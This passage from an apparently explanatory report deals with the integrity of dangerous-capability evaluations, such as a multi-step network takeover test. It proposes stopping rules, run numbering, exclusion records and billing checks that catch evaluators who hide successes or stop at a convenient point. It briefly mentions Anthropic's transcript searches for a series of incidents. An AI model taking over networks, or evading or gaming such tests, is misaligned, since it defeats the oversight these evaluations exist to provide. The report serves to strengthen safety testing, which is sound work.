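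Kaur's reporting template is the most detailed on statistics. It has entries for the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, the trial unit, the costs and prior odds behind the standard of evidence, and the success rate on a positive control. It has no entry for a stopping rule, excluded runs or unused budget. Kaur separately recommends registering the sampling strategy and decision criteria "before deployment decisions are made". Taken literally, that wording would allow a developer to register them after seeing the results, so the deadline should be the first run.

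*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects scores others have published and shows what information is missing. The paper applies the system to about 100,000 results from 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. By design, the system leaves commitments made before a test, and changes made during it, to preregistration. A card can therefore show a token limit but not whether the evaluators chose it before they saw how the model performed.

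The American standards institute has also drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network drew on the draft for its own advice on cost control, which is to choose enough questions and trials for useful statistics within the budget. That advice helps evaluators set the size of a test, but it does not commit them to finishing it. Such a commitment matters less for an ordinary benchmark, which ends after a fixed list of questions, than for a network takeover test, where evaluators could always make another run.

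Evaluators could close most of these gaps by adding five items to Kaur's template:

- The stopping rule and the date they registered it.
- The numbers of runs planned, started, completed and excluded.
- The reason for each exclusion.
- The tokens, time and money allowed and used.
- The event that ended the test.

### Signs that evaluators broke the plan

An outside reviewer can compare the finished report with the registered plan, but the report may not show that the evaluators broke the plan. Evidence of a breach is usually in records that they did not write for publication.

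| Sign | Records to compare |
|---|---|
| Evaluators reclassified successes as errors | The scorer's original output, the transcript, and the date and author of each change |
| Runs are missing from the logs | Run numbers issued in advance, computer usage and the model provider's bills |
| The model did not use the declared budget | Tokens and time used in each run, the last action, and the requests to continue |
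| Someone calculated the bound at a convenient moment | The registered number of runs, the dates of each analysis, and the log of who viewed the results |
| The method changed during the final runs | The version of the code, prompt and model used in each run |

Successes deserve close scrutiny, so evaluators will find more faults in them than in failures, but the pattern of exclusions can still give reason to doubt the stated cause. Suppose evaluators void five of 100 runs, citing random technical faults, and those five include all three recorded successes. If the faults were random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 16,000. The reviewer should read all three transcripts before accepting the explanation, though the pattern would not prove misconduct, because a faulty scorer can create false successes.

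If evaluators make 101 runs and can secretly delete one success, the chance that a model at the danger threshold appears to fail 100 times rises from 0.6% to 3.6%. To prevent this, the testing system should number each run before it starts and keep that number even if the run crashes, so the reviewer can look for gaps. When the developer hosts the model and an outside team runs the test, each has its own usage record, so neither can easily remove a run alone.

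Runs can also go missing by accident. Anthropic's first search for the incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and it contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A complete list of runs would help evaluators notice a gap like this sooner, because they could check every run against the list instead of relying on a search.

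Bills can reveal an unused budget. If 100 runs, each with a $1,000 limit, cost only $4,000 in total, the reviewer should check whether the model stopped early and whether the evaluators asked it to continue. A low bill is not always a problem, since the model may be cheap to run or may have exhausted its options.

A reviewer can use the number of runs to spot a convenient stopping point. In the network example, totals of 93 and 124 are suspicious because a developer who kept extending the test after a success would stop there. If the developer planned 100 runs but stopped at 93, the reviewer should ask why. The reviewer can also check the log of who viewed the results to see whether anyone was watching the bound.

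To allow these comparisons, evaluators should keep the full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final, as the Network recommends. They should apply the label before the run starts. Otherwise a team could label an unwelcome success as a debugging run afterwards, and the log would still look complete.

### Following a promising lead

The most practical objection to a fixed plan is that it could stop evaluators from using what they learn. Suppose the model reaches step 30 of the 32-step takeover on run 62, then fails because one of its tools cannot open a file. The evaluators think they can fix the tool in an afternoon. A plan that made them wait until run 100 to fix it would make the test worse at finding dangerous capabilities.

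The plan should therefore allow more effort at any time and restrict only how evaluators may claim a negative result. They can fix the tool immediately and try again, labelling the new runs as exploratory. A verified success in any of those runs is a positive result, but failures do not count towards the 100.

Evaluators who want to show that a model can do something may keep trying until an attempt works, because that is the purpose of the search. A developer would have a stronger objection if they estimated the model's success rate this way, so they estimate it only from runs with the frozen method.

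If the repaired tool seems to help, the evaluators should adopt it, freeze the new method and start another 100 runs. If they finished the last 38 runs with the old tool instead, they would report a negative result for a method they knew to be inferior. The 62 runs that no longer count cost about $10,400, at $168 each. To discourage evaluators from keeping the old tool to save that money, the plan can require them to sign a statement, like the one METR proposed, that they know of no easy change likely to improve the model's performance greatly.

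Preregistration allows such changes. *PREP-Eval*, the protocol paper by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes the plan as "not carved in stone" and lets evaluators return to an earlier stage when they discover a problem. The original plan stays on record, so readers can see what changed and whether the evaluators had seen results before changing it.

A small team may not be able to afford both to follow a lead and to do another 100 runs. It can prepare by setting aside money for exploration, perhaps enough for 20 runs. If following the lead costs more than that and the team cannot finish the main test, the result is inconclusive. The report should then describe the lead in enough detail for another team to follow it.
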